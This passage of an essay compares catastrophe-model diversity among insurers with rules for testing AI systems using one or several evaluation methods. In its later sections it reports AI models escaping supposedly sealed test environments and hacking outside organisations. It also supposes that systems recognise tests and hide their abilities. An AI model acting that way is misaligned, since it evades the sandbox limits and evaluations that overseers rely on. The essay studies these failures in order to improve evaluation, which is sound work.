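Bermuda is outside the EU and has its own capital rules, although the European Commission recognises them as equivalent to Solvency II. The survey therefore shows at most what was happening in a closely connected market. It cannot show directly how Solvency II affected the insurers subject to it.

The timing doesn't fit well either. By the end of 2015, just before Solvency II took effect, the share of insurers using three vendors had already fallen by 15 of the 21 percentage points it would lose by 2017, and the share using only one had risen by 9 of the 20 points it would gain. Solvency II could still have contributed, because the EU adopted the directive in 2009 and insurers spent years preparing for it. A multinational group might have simplified its modelling in Bermuda while preparing its European model for approval.

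A simpler explanation for part of the trend is that EQECAT lost its customers. About 24% of the insurers used its model in 2011, always alongside another vendor's, and by 2017 none did. With one of the three vendors gone, no insurer could use all three. The survey does not give insurers' reasons for dropping EQECAT, but the cost of a third model is at least as plausible a reason as European law. EQECAT's decline also does not explain why so many insurers later went from two vendors to one.

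A better test would compare European insurers that sought approval for an internal model with similar insurers that stayed on the standard formula, before and after 2016. If vendors were dropped only by insurers that sought approval, Solvency II would be the likely cause. Heinrich and colleagues do not make this comparison. They infer the link from the strictness of the rules and the small number of vendors, then use their simulation to study the separate question of what happens when insurers share few models.

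Insurance Europe also reports that most of the seven reinsurers use their own internal models and were doing so long before 2016, which counts against the idea that approval drove insurers away from building models. Together with the other members of their trade bodies, the seven receive around 60% of the world's reinsurance premiums. Companies of that size can afford to build their own models. However, an "internal" model may still contain a vendor's storm model, so this does not show that the reinsurers' estimates of catastrophe losses are independent.

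### Approved models can still disagree

If approval forced models to be alike, insurers with approved models should get similar answers to the same question. EIOPA tests this every year for the risk that investments lose value. Its *Market and Credit Risk Comparative Study YE2024* compares the "risk charges" that insurers' models produce for a selection of asset portfolios. A risk charge is the once-in-200-years loss as a share of the portfolio's value. If a model gives a charge of 20% for a portfolio worth €100 million, the insurer should be ready to lose €20 million on it.

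EIOPA (2026) reports "moderate to significant dispersion in some asset model outputs" in its latest results. The 22 participants came from seven member states and held close to 100% of the euro investments of all insurers with approved models for these risks. EIOPA had already announced "continuing dispersion" two years earlier, as reported in PwC Plus' *EIOPA’s year-end 2022 study on market and credit risk modelling*.

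This is good evidence that a supervisor can approve models one by one without making them identical. It is weaker evidence about storms, because storm models usually come from a few vendors, whereas insurers can calibrate an investment model on years of market prices. Disagreement also varies with the kind of risk. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the models differed more on lower-rated corporate bonds and property than on the major share indices. ICISA, the trade association for credit and surety insurers, reports that EIOPA found no major differences in capital requirements among those insurers that use internal models.

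Models that give different results can still share an error. According to the same summary, almost none of the firms explicitly modelled physical climate risk, such as the fall in property values that more frequent floods could cause. If that omission proves serious, the variety in the rest of their calculations will not protect them.

### How a check can pull models together

The tool that lets supervisors compare insurers' models may also make those models more alike. Article 122 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) allows supervisors to require insurers to run their models on "benchmark portfolios", using outside assumptions in place of their own data. The purpose is to verify each model's calibration and check that the model is "in line with generally accepted market practice".

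Suppose ten insurers run their storm models on the same imaginary set of houses. Nine estimate a loss of about €100 million and the tenth estimates €160 million. The supervisor will ask the tenth insurer to explain the difference. It may have made a programming error, which the comparison is meant to catch. But if the other nine license the same vendor's model, and that model underestimates flooding, the tenth insurer is the only one that is right. The comparison won't reveal this, and the tenth insurer can end the discussion most easily by moving its estimate closer to €100 million.

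Chaplin says supervisors use approval to get more cautious assumptions, so an insurer with an unusually low result would probably face more pressure than one with a high result. If so, benchmarking would raise the models' results as well as bring them closer together. Shared errors would then be more likely to leave insurers with too much capital than too little, which is wasteful but much less dangerous.

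Some evidence suggests that these checks change models. Chaplin, writing about the UK regulator's version of the rule, says that benchmarking may "to a degree" limit the individuality of insurers' models. Hamer says that EIOPA's work, including its comparative studies, has led to changes in internal models, but does not say whether the models became more alike. EIOPA attributes part of the dispersion in its latest study to features of the models and businesses that supervisors already know about, so it does not treat every difference as a mistake. It still calls for continued supervisory attention, and in 2025 it asked for more consistency in how national supervisors approve and oversee models. Supervisors could apply the same standards and still accept different models. But they have also asked EIOPA for guidance on complex models, especially for natural catastrophes, and if they all follow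 the same guidance, they may come to expect the same kind of model.

According to Chaplin, the UK has since allowed its regulator to approve a model that falls short of the standards and require the insurer to hold extra capital, instead of rejecting the model. This might make it easier for an insurer to keep an unusual model, because an insurer that disagreed with the regulator could still get approval by holding more capital.

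### When the models left out the same loss

In 2011 Thailand had its heaviest flooding in 50 years. Many of its industrial estates stood on former rice fields, which are natural floodplains, so the water hit many factories at once. Thailand then accounted for a quarter of the world hard drive market, and companies in other countries lost income because their suppliers could not deliver. Some had contingent business interruption cover, which insures against such losses, but the working party reports that catastrophe models did not take these losses into account. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated that the floods would cost it £1.4 billion.

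The working party describes this as a gap in catastrophe models generally, not a flaw in one vendor's product. An insurer that had bought a second vendor's model would probably have missed the same losses. It would have done better to ask which of its customers depended on factories in the same floodplain, which does not require a catastrophe model.

The gap also appeared in a regulator's own test. For its 2015 stress test, the Bermuda Monetary Authority had insurers estimate their losses in 18 standard disasters. It told them to leave out contingent business interruption for the hurricanes and the two Californian earthquakes. Every insurer that followed the instructions would have left out the same kind of loss, four years after the Thai floods. The authority also asked each insurer for a worst case based on its own assumptions, in which the insurer could include such losses.

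A large loss that the models leave out would not necessarily bankrupt an insurer. In 2024, the average Bermuda insurer's modeled loss after reinsurance, averaged over the worst 1% of years, was 29.5% of its capital. The true loss would have to be more than three times as large to use up all the capital. That is a comfortable margin for an average insurer if its reinsurers can pay, but weaker insurers will have less.

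Vendors add new loss data with each release of their models, but insurers can also correct a model without waiting for the next release, by adding a percentage to its results. If the model gives an extreme loss of $100 million and the insurer adds 5%, it plans for $105 million. In Bermuda the average addition had fallen to 5.4% by 2016, and the authority suggested that better models and data had reduced the need for it. By 2024 the average had risen to 11.9%, which the authority attributes to rising claims costs, climate change and "secondary perils", the smaller but more frequent kinds of disaster. Insurers had learned from experience that the models' results were too low, and they raised them.

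These corrections are rough. In 2024, 57.9% of the insurers estimated the percentage instead of working it out analytically. The corrections also depend on claims being frequent enough to reveal errors. The working party points out that when losses are rare, an insurer that underestimates them can charge less and win business for years before it finds out. Its competitors then have to cut their own prices or lose customers, so the whole market can gradually make the same mistake even if every insurer has a different model.

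## What does the insurance simulation show about using few models?

In the simulation by Heinrich and colleagues, disasters are less likely to bankrupt many insurers at once when insurers use several models that make errors in different places. The researchers assumed that the models' errors differ, so the simulation does not show that this is true of real models. It also does not test any policy for getting insurers to use more models. Still, mass bankruptcies of insurers are too rare to study directly, so simulating a market is a reasonable way to find out how much shared errors could matter.

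### How the simulated market works

The simulation is "agent-based", meaning it tracks each firm separately and lets the firms' decisions affect one another. It runs for 4,000 steps of about a month each. The researchers discard the first 1,200 so that the starting conditions don't influence the results.

Customers own 20,000 properties of equal value, spread about evenly over four regions. They approach one insurer at a time and accept the going price if that insurer offers them cover. The price is the same in every region and falls as the industry's total capital grows.

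Disasters strike each region at random and damage every property there to some degree. The losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict. If *D* is the share of the region's value that a disaster destroys, its probability density is proportional to

1/*D*³, for *D* between 1/4 and 1.

The average disaster therefore destroys 40% of the value, and one in five destroys more than half.

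In the simulation, insurers collect premiums, pay claims and give 40% of any profits to shareholders. They can buy reinsurance for each region, which covers losses above a deductible of 25–30% of the risk they hold there. If an insurer can't get reinsurance for five months, it issues a catastrophe bond instead. Investors in the bond receive regular payments, but their money goes towards the insurer's losses if a disaster covered by the bond happens.

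Before accepting a customer, an insurer uses its risk model to estimate the once-in-200 loss in each region. It can accept the customer only if

capital ≥ *μ* × the largest of the four estimates.

Here *μ* is a safety margin, normally set at 2. The insurer also tries to keep the four estimates roughly equal, so that it doesn't depend too much on one region.

The simulation has four risk models, all wrong by a factor of 2. Model 1 understates the risk in region A and overstates it in the other three regions. Model 2 understates the risk in region B, model 3 in region C and model 4 in region D. Reinsurers use these models too.

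The researchers compared four settings. In one, every firm uses model 1. In the other three, the firms divide equally among two, three or all four models. The researchers ran each setting 400 times, using the same 400 disaster histories, so no setting could do better just because its disasters were milder.

### One disaster, with one model and with four

Suppose an insurer has €100 million of capital and no reinsurance. With a safety margin of 2, its estimated extreme loss in any region can be at most €50 million. If it uses model 1, which underestimates the risk in region A by half, an estimate of €50 million there means a true extreme loss of €100 million. In the other regions, the same estimate means a true extreme loss of only €25 million.

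Now a disaster slightly worse than the true once-in-200 level strikes region A. The insurer loses a little over €100 million and goes bankrupt. If every other insurer uses model 1 and has taken on as much business as it can, they all go bankrupt together.

If only a quarter of the insurers use model 1, only that quarter fails. The rest overestimated the danger in region A and took on less business there, so each loses about €25 million and survives.

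But the other three models have blind spots too. When every insurer uses model 1, an equally severe disaster in region B bankrupts nobody. When they use four models, it bankrupts the quarter that use model 2. If such disasters are equally likely in all four regions, the average number of bankruptcies per disaster is the same in both markets, so using more models only spreads the bankruptcies across more disasters.

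That can still be a large improvement, because the surviving insurers may be able to take over the failed ones' customers.

### How often many firms failed at once

Heinrich and colleagues counted the events in which more than 10% of all insurers and reinsurers went bankrupt. An event could last several months, as long as at least one firm failed in each. These are the totals over 400 runs:

| Models in use | Normal margin, with reinsurance | Normal margin, no reinsurance | Thin margin, with reinsurance | Thin margin, no reinsurance |
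| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

With the normal margin and reinsurance, going from one model to four reduced these events by 63%, from 4,212 (about 10.5 per run) to 1,561 (about 3.9 per run). The paper at one point describes these totals as numbers of firms, but they are numbers of events. Going from one model to two prevented 1,199 events, while going from three to four prevented only 420.

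The largest events were also smaller with more models. Some events bankrupted more than a third of all firms when there was one model, but only a few bankrupted more than 27% when there were four.

Part of the 63% reduction depends on how large the researchers required an event to be before they counted it. Suppose a disaster bankrupts a fifth of the firms that use one model. If every firm uses that model, 20% of all firms fail and the event counts, but if only a quarter of firms use it, 5% of all firms fail and the event doesn't count. The total number of bankruptcy events, including small ones, differed little between the settings, which fits the idea that diversity mainly breaks up large events.

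The entry rate gives another reason to think that diversity did not prevent firms from leaving the market. New insurers enter at a constant average rate of 0.3 a month, and once the market has settled down, insurers must leave at the same rate, either through bankruptcy or because they can't find enough business. With one model, the market had about 54 insurers on average, so a typical insurer lasted about 54/0.3 = 180 months, or 15 years. With four models it had about 66, and they lasted about 18 years. Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco write in a summary for Oxford's mathematics department that four models allow around 20% more firms to survive, by which they mean that about 20% more firms operate at any one time.

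### More customers had insurance

Using more models also reduced the average number of uninsured properties. Compared with one model, the average fell by 25% with two models, 40% with three and 50% with four. About 6,000 of the 20,000 properties were uninsured with one model, and about 3,000 with four.

Heinrich and colleagues explain that insurers find it harder to spread their business across regions when there is only one model. The example above suggests why. If everyone uses model 1, each insurer is willing to bear a true extreme loss of €100 million in region A but only €25 million in each of the others. Insurers may then offer more cover in region A than customers there need, while turning away customers elsewhere. If the insurers divide equally among four models, they will be willing to bear an average of about €44 million each in every region.

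Some of the added cover comes from insurers that underestimate the danger, which makes this benefit less attractive. In the example with four models, the quarter of insurers that understate the risk in region A would provide 57% of the cover available there, so a customer in that region is more likely than not to have an insurer with the wrong model for it. The simulated insurers all charge the same price. In a real market, insurers that underestimate a risk can charge less to cover it, so their share might be even higher.

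The results for unpaid claims are also mixed. Using too few models raises the risk of nonpayment, according to the abstract, and very large numbers of unpaid claims were more common with one model. But unpaid claims were lower with one model because fewer customers had insurance, according to a footnote in the 2019 preprint by Heinrich and colleagues. Only the average over the worst cases was higher.

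### Reinsurance has two opposite effects

Reinsurance pays part of a loss that might otherwise bankrupt an insurer, which helps most when every insurer has made the same mistake. But if a reinsurer fails, even an insurer that estimated its own risk accurately may not get the money it was counting on.

With the normal margin and one model, the protection slightly outweighed the dependence, and reinsurance reduced large events by 4%. With more than one model, the dependence was stronger, and reinsurance increased large events by 23% with two models, 17% with three and 27% with four. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's table; its text says "up to 20%".) With the thin margin, reinsurance increased large events in every setting and nearly doubled them with four models.

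This is probably because reinsurance links firms that use different models. Without reinsurance, a disaster in region A would mainly threaten firms that use model 1, but the disaster can also bankrupt a reinsurer that uses model 1, which harms insurers that use the other three models.

Something similar nearly caused part of the Lloyd's market to collapse after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil rig. Heinrich and colleagues describe how reinsurers there had unknowingly insured one another in several layers. The same firms had to pay repeatedly for one disaster, and the resulting shortage of cash delayed payments to others.

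The comparison is imperfect, though, because the market had more insurers without reinsurance. It had about 70 with one model in use and 120 with four, compared with about 50 and 65 with reinsurance. More firms therefore had to fail without reinsurance for an event to pass the 10% threshold. Reinsurance also reduced the number of uninsured properties in most settings, so the results are not an argument for abolishing it.

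### A bigger safety margin did more than extra models

The thin margin in the table is *μ* = 1, where insurers hold only as much capital as they need according to their model. In the earlier example, an insurer with €100 million of capital could then take on risks with a true extreme loss of €200 million in the region where its model understates losses. A disaster half that bad would use up all its capital. With the normal margin of 2, the extra capital exactly offsets the model's error.

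With one model, a thin margin and reinsurance, the simulation produced 22,486 large events. Switching to four models reduced them by 54%, while keeping one model and doubling the margin reduced them by 81%. Doubling the margin also had the larger effect without reinsurance, reducing large events by 80%, compared with 75% for four models.

The paper concludes that diversity helps especially when the margin is low. Diversity did prevent more events at the low margin, but with reinsurance it prevented a smaller percentage of them (54%) than at the normal margin (63%).

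A larger margin means that an insurer with the same capital can accept only half as much estimated risk. The paper doesn't compare this drawback with the cost of using more models. But a regulator worried about shared errors should at least consider requiring more capital, because that works even if all the models have the same blind spot. Combining more capital with more models worked best in the simulation.

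### Were insurers more profitable?

According to the abstract, using too few models also lowers profits for the industry as a whole. In INET Oxford's press release for the study, *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models*, Torsten Heinrich likewise says that the industry could be "both more robust and more profitable". But none of the paper's tables compares profits between the settings.

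The closest evidence on profit is that insurers had 55% more spare capital with four models than with one, and reinsurers had 76% more. Firms build up capital by retaining profits, but they also bring capital when they enter the market, and more firms were operating at any one time with four models. The extra capital therefore need not mean extra profit.

The other figures don't settle the matter. Insurance cost only 0.9% more with four models. Insurers covered 21% more properties (about 17,000 instead of 14,000), but there were also 21% more insurers. The average insurer therefore covered about as many properties as before, at nearly the same price. The whole industry may well have earned more because it sold more insurance, but it would also have paid more claims.

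### How realistic is the simulated market?

Heinrich and colleagues checked whether their simulated market behaves like a real one. Real insurance prices rise and fall in a long, irregular cycle, and the simulated prices do too. The cycle tends to repeat after about eight years in the real data and after eight or eleven in the simulation. The simulation also produces a few large insurers and many small ones, as real markets do.

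These checks are reasonable but weak. The real price data cover only about 25 years, or roughly three cycles. The paper also reports that real and simulated prices have almost the same average and variability, but this is after rescaling the simulated prices. Suitable rescaling can make any fluctuating series match on both measures. More importantly, a simulation could reproduce the price cycle and still be wrong about how many insurers fail when they share a model.

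The paper also seems inconsistent about how often disasters strike. It says that each region has one every 33 years on average, but its calculations use a rate of 0.03 per time step. A time step is about a month, so that rate would mean a disaster every 33 months. The results fit the higher frequency better. With one model and a thin margin, there were about 56 large bankruptcy events per run, but one disaster per region every 33 years would produce only about 40 disasters in a 333-year run.

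The simulated insurers also prepare only for a single once-in-200 disaster, whereas Solvency II requires insurers to prepare for a year's total losses. The researchers chose this simplification to save computing time and acknowledge that it makes bankruptcies more frequent. The table is therefore useful for comparing the settings, but not for estimating how often real insurers would fail.

The researchers also varied the interest rate, the size of the models' errors, the relative starting capital of insurers and reinsurers, and the length of contracts. The main result held, but they used fewer and shorter runs for these checks. They caution that they can't say how much the figures would change. They describe the simulation as an "entirely hypothetical world" and say that matching it to real market data is a task for future research. The press release, by contrast, says the study "modelled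 the EU catastrophe insurance industry".

### The models never share a blind spot

The most important assumption is that no two models understate the risk in the same region. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of diversity when the models' errors are as different as possible. If all four models understated the risk in region A, a severe disaster there would threaten every insurer, regardless of how many models they used.

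Real models can miss the same risk, as they did with the supply-chain losses from the 2011 floods in Thailand. If the models' errors partly overlapped, the benefit of using several would presumably fall between zero and the 63% in the simulation, but the researchers did not test this. Whether the errors of AI safety tests overlap is a separate empirical question.

The four models are also equally good, which was sensible because it let the researchers separate the effect of diversity from the effect of quality. In practice, though, the fourth-best model may be much worse than the best. If a regulator made a quarter of insurers use a model that understated the risk in two regions, the harm from its errors could outweigh the benefit of variety.

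The simulation also assumes that firms do not choose their models. The researchers divide the firms equally among the models, and no model is more lenient overall than the others, so firms would have little reason to switch. If one model gave lower risk estimates everywhere, insurers that wanted to hold less capital might all pick it, and a market with four approved models could end up using only one.

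Finally, the simulated models stay equally wrong for all 333 years, whereas real insurers can correct a model's results after unexpectedly high claims, as those in Bermuda did. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the harm from sharing a model that understates common losses, though this matters less for very rare losses.

### What regulators can take from it

The simulation shows that relying on few models *can* be dangerous. Heinrich and colleagues go too far when they say that their results confirm worries that the industry uses dangerously few, because showing that would require realistic errors, capital and disaster rates. The figures in the press release also compare four models with one, whereas the insurers in the Bermuda survey already divide between two main vendors. Going from two models to four reduced large events by 48% in the simulation, which is a large benefit but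 smaller than the one in the press release.

The simulation includes no regulator and no approval of models, so it cannot show that certification reduces diversity. The only part of Solvency II it uses is the once-in-200 standard. It also can't show whether using several models *within* a firm would help, because each firm uses only one. The simulation comes closest to an assignment rule, under which the regulator divides firms equally among equally good methods. A menu rule would produce the same result only if firms happened to spread themselves out.

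The researchers recommend that regulators "incentivize model diversity", which is much weaker than requiring it. They don't propose a particular incentive, and their simulation leaves out what real insurers pay to adopt and maintain a model. Cundy's *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* quotes Dickie Whitaker, chief executive of the open-source modelling platform Oasis, as saying that the cost of getting multiple models approved under Solvency II has discouraged insurers from using more. Whitaker has an interest in this, since Oasis exists to make more models available. But if approval costs are the obstacle, lowering them would be an obvious incentive to try.

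EIOPA rejected the claim that Solvency II discourages using multiple models. It told Cundy that supervisors can't judge insurers only by the number of models they use, because the models' quality matters too. The simulation can't settle that dispute, since all its models are equally good. EIOPA was nevertheless exploring open-source catastrophe models for its future work on the standard formula.

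The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority can instead look for errors that insurers' models share, without making any insurer change its model. It told Cundy that its stress tests use catastrophe models beyond those of the dominant vendors, to find out whether insurers rely too much on one of them. It also does its own research to challenge the vendors' estimates, including a 2018 study of how US hurricanes cluster. These methods can find only errors that the regulator's own models and research don't share.

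## When does using different methods reduce harm?

Testing every AI system with several methods reduces harm if the methods have different blind spots. The benefit is less clear when each developer uses a different method from its rivals. This makes it less likely that every developer releases a dangerous system, but more likely that at least one does. Which effect matters more depends on how much worse four dangerous releases are than one, and on whether developers share their test results with one another.

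### Four developers with the same danger

Imagine four developers, each with a new system that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Every available evaluation method has a 10% chance of having a blind spot for this ability. A method with the blind spot passes any of the four systems, and a method without it catches any of them. For now, assume that the blind spots are independent, so learning that one method has the blind spot doesn't change the probability that another does.

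Under a single-method rule, there is a 10% chance that the regulator has certified a blind method. If it has, all four dangerous systems go on sale, and otherwise none do.

A menu rule produces the most diversity if each developer picks a different method. The chance that all four methods work is then 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the chance of at least one dangerous release is 0.344. All four systems are released only if all four methods fail, and the chance of that is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. These figures would be the same under an assignment rule that gives each developer a different method.

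Under a battery rule that requires every developer to use the same two methods, the systems pass only if both methods are blind, which has a probability of 0.1² = 0.01.

| Rule | Average number of dangerous releases | Chance of at least one | Chance of all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single method | 0.4 | 10% | 10% |
| Menu, four different methods | 0.4 | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| Battery, two methods for everyone | 0.04 | 1% | 1% |

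The menu rule spreads out dangerous releases without reducing their average number. Extra risk models had a similar effect in the insurance simulation, where they spread bankruptcies across more disasters. The battery does reduce the average number of dangerous releases, but it takes eight test runs instead of four.

A regulator with four methods on its menu could instead run all four on every system. The chance of any dangerous release would then be 0.01%, so this larger battery is as good as the menu at preventing four dangerous releases at once and far better at preventing even one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hiring. Employers with different algorithms make better use of information than employers who share one algorithm of the same quality. But if all the employers share an ensemble that combines the different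 algorithms, they do at least as well and often better. Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether such ensembles are practical. For AI evaluations, the four-method battery would take sixteen test runs.

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), is more favourable to diversity. It proves that a group can make worse decisions overall by converging on one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. This result doesn't obviously apply to safety evaluation. In the paper's model, employers compete for the same applicants, so one employer's choice affects who is left for the next, whereas each AI developer tests its own system.

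### How harm grows with the number of releases

To choose between the rules, a regulator has to decide how much worse four dangerous releases are than one. The table gives the average harm under four assumptions, with the harm from a single release set to 1.

| Rule | Four releases are no worse than one | Four are 4 times as bad | Four are 16 times as bad | Four are 256 times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
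| Single method | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 25.60 |
| Menu, four different methods | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| Battery, two methods for everyone | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2.56 |

(In the last three columns, harm grows with the number of releases, its square and its fourth power.)

If harm is proportional to the number of releases, the menu and the single method are equally good. If harm grows faster than the number of releases, the menu is better, and if it grows more slowly, the single method is better. The two-method battery is better than the single method in every column. It is also better than the menu unless four releases are roughly 90 times as bad as one.

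### If one dangerous release is enough

Somebody who wants to make a virus needs only one system that will help, and can try all four, so the menu rule more than triples this kind of risk compared with a single method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could also devastate the whole industry, because an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident might destroy the public's trust.

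The menu's 34.4% is an instance of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* people can take a harmful step alone, and each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released them, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for all. AI developers also earn money from releasing their systems, so the problem may be worse among them.

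The philosophers suggest that each person should demand stronger evidence before acting when more people could act. In their numerical example, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation above zero for two people and a full standard deviation for four. A regulator with a menu rule could similarly set stricter pass marks than it would for a single method. Fewer unsafe systems would then pass, but more safe ones would be stopped.

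### If dangerous systems do more damage together

AI customers, like insurance customers, may need a sound competitor to switch to. If regulators found a danger in one system after its release and withdrew it, hospitals and software companies could switch to another developer. But if all four systems had the same undiscovered danger, these customers might have no safe alternative. The menu rule makes such a shared danger much less likely.

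Systems that act alike can also do more damage together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in simulated financial decisions, cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. It finds that highly capable models from different companies can make more similar errors than weaker models from the same company. But having developers use different tests wouldn't necessarily help, because each model might pass every test of its own behaviour and the danger would appear only when many models acted in the same market. The paper therefore recommends auditing groups of models as well as individual ones.

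Both patterns of harm are plausible, but for dangers such as biological weapons, it seems more realistic to assume that one release is enough to cause the harm. Even where several releases do disproportionately more harm than one, the two-method battery is better than the menu unless the disproportion is extreme. The case for making developers use different methods from one another is therefore weaker for AI than for insurance, where the main worry is that many firms will fail at once.

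### Banks have the same dilemma

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies this conflict in a mathematical model of banks. Each bank divides its money among several kinds of asset, which gain and lose value independently, and it fails if its total losses are too large. The harm to society is *k*^*s*, where *k* is the number of banks that fail. Two failures are therefore twice as bad as one if *s* = 1, and more than twice as bad if *s* is larger.

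A bank usually makes itself safer by spreading its money across all available assets. But if every bank does this, they all hold the same portfolio and fail at the same time.

In an example with invented numbers, there are two banks and two assets, and a bank fails if it loses more than 25% of its money. In a given year each asset has a 9% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%.

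- If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 0.1² = 1%.
- If each bank splits its money equally, it survives a 40% fall in one asset, because it loses only 20% overall. It fails if both assets fall by 40% or if either falls by 80%, which has a probability of 2.8%. But then the other bank fails too.

Splitting the money makes each bank much safer but makes it nearly three times as likely that both will fail. On these numbers, the regulator should want the banks to specialise only if two failures together are more than ten times as costly as a single one.

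Beale and colleagues found that the expected cost of failures in their model depends largely on how much risk the banks take and how different their portfolios are. They suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways, which might make the system more stable with less extra capital.

Requiring every AI developer to use the same battery of methods is like requiring every bank to hold the same mixed portfolio. It improves each developer's testing but leaves them all with the same remaining blind spot. The regulator could instead give each of the four developers its own pair of methods, eight in all. That would make the chance that all four release dangerous systems negligible, but it would raise the chance that at least one does from 1% to 3.9%. If one release is enough to cause a catastrophe, all the developers should use the same battery.

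### If developers share their alarms

So far, each developer has acted only on its own test. Now suppose that any developer whose method finds the danger tells the other three, who then retest their systems with that method. A dangerous system is released only if all four methods miss the danger, so under the menu rule the chance of at least one dangerous release falls from 34.4% to 0.01%.

Sharing alarms among developers who use different methods is as good as the four-method battery, and it takes about 4.4 test runs on average instead of 16, because only developers whose own method missed the danger have to test again. Under a single-method rule, sharing alarms achieves nothing in this example, since every developer already has the same result.

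The sharing has to be reliable, though. If it works only half the time, the chance of at least one dangerous release is still 17%. It has to work about 71% of the time for the menu to match the single method's 10%, and about 97% of the time to match the two-method battery's 1%.

Something similar happened after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations to check whether its model Claude, like OpenAI's models, had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. It found three incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations, PBS reported, and urged other developers to do similar reviews. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

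A later search by Anthropic found a shared source of error. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search identified four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner.

This is encouraging evidence that developers will recheck their systems after a competitor raises an alarm. But the alarm came from a break-in, and Anthropic discovered its own incidents only after they had happened. For a menu rule to work like a battery, developers would have to share what they find before anyone releases a system. A warning may be useless once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

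Developers might not share enough information for several reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions antitrust law and the difficulty of building trust between competitors. Bostrom and colleagues point out that information can itself be dangerous, and a detailed account of how a system helped with a virus could be an example. They also note that people with all the same facts may still disagree about what to do.

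But developers do have reasons to cooperate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that news of a new capability or risk can help other developers improve their own safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). We don't know whether such cooperation would be as reliable as the example requires.

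### If the methods share blind spots

The figures for the battery assume that the methods' blind spots are independent, which is optimistic. To allow for overlap, one adds the covariance of the misses to the probability under independence, as in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. For two methods that each miss the danger with probability *q*, this gives

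P(both miss) = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the methods always miss the same dangers. With *q* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.3, the probability that both methods miss a danger is 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037. This fairly modest correlation makes the two-method battery almost four times as likely to fail as it would be with independent methods, but still much less likely to fail than one method.

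More methods may not help much if the overlap has a single cause. Suppose that 3 percentage points of each method's 10% miss rate come from systems that recognise when they are being tested and hide their abilities, and that the remaining misses are independent. A second method then reduces the chance of a miss from 10% to 3.5%, but a third and fourth together reduce it only to 3.0%. Adding more methods can't reduce it below 3% unless at least one is a test that such systems don't recognise.

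Under a menu rule, overlap between methods makes the results more like those of a single method, with fewer isolated failures and more joint ones. When two developers use different methods, the chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous system falls from 19% if the methods' misses are independent to 16.3% if the misses have a correlation of 0.3. The chance that both do so rises from 1% to 3.7%.

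In medicine, repeating a test can add little. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If the second had been independent, the pair should have caught 99% of cancers on average. But the second test also missed the cancer that the first had missed, so it caught no additional cases. Ten cancers are too few to give a precise estimate, and a different kind of test might have done better. Still, the result is a warning against counting a repeat of the same method as a second method.

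### False alarms add up

Suppose a system is safe and each method has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If failing any one method blocks the release, the chance of blocking the safe system is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% with two methods and 18.5% with four. In the stool-test data, counting a positive result on either test raised false alarms from 129 to 177 among 1,299 people without cancer.

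Whether a second method is worth the extra safe systems it blocks depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they could do. If 100 out of every 10,000 systems are dangerous, a second independent method catches 9 more of them but also blocks about 470 more safe systems, or 52 for each extra dangerous one. If the two methods' misses have a correlation of 0.3, it blocks about 75 safe systems for each extra dangerous one. That could easily be worthwhile for a danger that might kill millions of people, but not for one that would cause minor embarrassment.

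Sharing alarms also spreads false alarms. If four developers use different methods and all retest with any method that raises an alarm, one faulty method could block all four systems even if they are safe. The chance of this is up to 18.5%, compared with 5% under a single-method rule. It would be better for an alarm to start an investigation than to block every release automatically.

A regulator could also require more than one alarm before it blocks a system. With three independent methods and a rule that two must agree, the chance of a miss is 2.8% and the chance of a false alarm is 0.7%, both lower than with one method. But this rule protects less against misses than blocking the system on any single alarm, which would miss the danger only 0.1% of the time. It would also work poorly if only one of the three methods could detect a certain danger, because that method's alarm would not be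 enough to block the system.

### When one good method is better than several

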